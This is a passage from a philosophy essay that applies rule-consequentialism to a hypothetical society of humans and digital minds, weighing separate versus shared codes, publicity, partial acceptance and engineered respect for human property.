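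Jenkins, in *Rule Consequentialism and Moral Relativism*, also expects several codes to produce more well-being than one, though he would weigh this against our allegiance to a universal morality. Digital minds are an obvious group to have their own code. For example, they would need rules about when they may copy themselves, and human children need not spend time learning those rules.

Hooker objects in his book that a theory with separate codes for groups is on the way to separate codes for sub-groups and finally for individuals. It would then lose the attractive idea of morality as a "collective, shared code". Kahn replies that the relative version has principled reasons to stop before it reaches individuals. But the populations in Kahn's examples are isolated, while humans and digital minds would compete for the same land and power. A code for digital minds would affect human owners immediately.

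Keeping a single code raises a problem because Hooker assumes that about 90 per cent of people accept the code. In a population of a trillion digital minds and eight billion humans, humans would be less than 1 per cent. Digital minds could make up the whole 90 per cent, and the theory might select a code that no human could learn. A rule-consequentialist could require 90 per cent of each group to accept the code, but that would again limit it to what humans can learn.

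Mulgan (2017), in *How should utilitarians think about the future?*, starts from the more practical question of what moral code we should teach the next generation. He thinks that current rule-utilitarianism does not accommodate the distant future, and he wants a theory that can adapt to a world broken by climate change and to digital and virtual futures. He idealises only the teaching, and judges a code by what real pupils would do after learning it. As long as the next generation is human, human learners remain the standard without a separate stipulation.

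In answering Mulgan's question, teachers can also consider what might go wrong. One of the futures he discusses contains digital beings but no consciousness, and anyone who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter would find it worthless. Children who had learned to hand over their property to any machine that seemed happy might help to create that future. But once the next generation included digital minds, teachers would have to ask the question again. The best code for a mixed class might be one that the human pupils found very hard.

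### A strict code for humans and a flexible one for machines

Suppose that humans learned never to take property except to prevent grave harm, while digital minds learned that they could take it whenever the gain was large enough. Each group would have a code suited to its abilities, but human owners would get little security, because a digital mind might take their property even if their neighbours never would. A human who wanted someone else's property could also get round her own code by leaving the decision to a digital assistant.

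The code could instead depend on whose property was at stake. Digital minds might follow flexible rules about each other's hardware, if they trusted each other's calculations, but strict rules about human property. Human owners would feel much safer. The code would also need a justification that digital minds could accept, since they would be the ones going without resources.

In *Publicity in morality* (2010), Hooker defends the idea, which John Rawls traced back to Kant, that moral rules must be suitable for everyone to know and acknowledge, for teaching to children, and for justifying one's behaviour to others. Humans and digital minds could all know about a code with different rules for each group, and each group could teach its own part. A digital mind would find it harder to justify taking someone's estate, because it would be relying on a permission that the owner did not have. People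 accept that ambulance drivers may go through red lights when other drivers may not, but they know that they may need an ambulance one day. The owner would have no similar reason to welcome the loss of her estate.

Hooker was answering Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who in *Secrecy in consequentialism* defend what the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called esoteric morality, the view that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. Bernard Williams condemned this view as "Government House utilitarianism", a comparison with colonial governors who ruled by principles they did not share with their subjects.

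A secret code for digital minds would remove the main reason for the property rule. Owners who didn't know about the permission wouldn't worry about it, so they would lose no assurance. If every claim was also genuine, the ceiling would fall to the owner's own loss, and rule-consequentialism would permit the same thefts as act-consequentialism. The publicity requirement blocks this result because it makes a rule-consequentialist count the fear that owners would feel if they knew. Even without the requirement, a secret permission might not work for long, because owners would probably notice if a huge population of digital minds kept taking estates.

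### When only one side keeps the rules

Podgorski, in *Wouldn't it be Nice?*, describes a well-known problem for simple versions of rule-consequentialism. Rules that would be excellent if everyone followed them can be extremely poor guides when some people do not. Hooker and others have responded by ranking codes on the assumption that not everyone accepts them. Hooker assumes 90 per cent acceptance, which suits human societies, where the people who reject the rules are mostly scattered and the rest can restrain them.

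If digital minds are made by copying, many of them could lack the same rule. Suppose five companies each supply a fifth of all digital minds, and one leaves out the property rule because it wants more resources for its own minds. A fifth of the digital population would then lack the rule from the start, and they would all be inclined to break it in the same circumstances. Ordinary policing might not cope with them.

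If humans followed the property rule and most digital minds did not, humans would still not steal from each other or take the digital minds' hardware. But owners could not count on keeping anything, and rules about punishment would be useless if nobody was strong enough to enforce them.

Digital minds might also respect human property while humans deleted them to free up processors. A code that let digital minds defend their hardware, or take back what humans had stolen, would probably do more good than one that required unconditional restraint. But it would have to limit their response to the people responsible. If digital minds could treat every human as a thief because some were, innocent owners would lose their security too.

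### Minds designed to respect property

Easy learning does not in itself favour a flexible code, because engineers who could copy a complicated code into a million minds could copy a strict respect for human property just as easily. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who have very good lives and want to uphold the norms that protect humans, including when they design later generations. This would help with the problem of partial acceptance, because minds that wanted to keep the rule would need little policing and could help to restrain the others.

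Shulman and Bostrom worry that there may be something wrong with engineering digital minds to agree to an arrangement. Most people accept parents and schools teaching children to respect their elders and existing institutions. Genetically engineering sperm and eggs to produce particular attitudes would be more controversial, partly because it would bypass the child's mind and will.

Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between choosing a digital mind's preferences and engineering a child's. First, parents can leave a child's genes alone, but there may be no default design for a digital mind. If programmers have to choose some set of preferences, it seems reasonable to choose one with good results. Second, an engineered child might have deeper desires that conflict with the implanted ones, and might sacrifice too much out of guilt. Engineers could perhaps avoid such conflicts in a digital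 mind by adding respect for human interests in a "light touch" way that leaves it free to pursue its other goals. Shulman and Bostrom do not claim that this fully answers the worry.

A rule-consequentialist should not put much weight on the agreement of such minds, since engineers could use the same methods to make minds that cheerfully agreed to their own deletion. Suppose the 120,000 minds in the rescue case would rather die than see anyone take the estate. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, saving them against their wishes might do them less good. If welfare consists in pleasure, each would still lose a good year by dying, and the total loss would be the same as before. Designing digital minds this way would make them more likely to keep the property rule, but a rule-consequentialist would still have to show that a strict rule did more good than a flexible one.

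Who does the designing also matters. The encyclopedia entry credits John Andrews, Robert Ehman and Andrew Moore with the objection that the teachers of the ideal code either already accept it, in which case the theory has to explain how they came to do so, or hold beliefs that will conflict with it. The teachers of digital minds would be companies and their staff. They would be tempted to make the property rule too strict if they owned estates, and too weak if they wanted other people's.

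### What owners would have to unlearn

If the ideal code let digital minds take human property, owners who grew up believing that no machine could have a claim on their land would find that code hard to accept. Hooker leaves that difficulty out of his theory, just as he leaves out the effort of unlearning racism, so it would not count in favour of the property rule.

An owner who has to leave her home and live on her savings is worse off no matter what she learned as a child, so the loss of the land itself counts against any code that permits taking it.

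Some losses are harder to classify. Suppose an owner spent forty years restoring her estate because she trusted that nobody could take it. If she had grown up with a more flexible code, she might have spent those years on something else, so her wasted work results partly from the change of code. On Hooker's approach, that part of the loss probably does not affect which code is ideal. It would still give a society that changed its rules a good reason to compensate her, or to give owners many years' notice.
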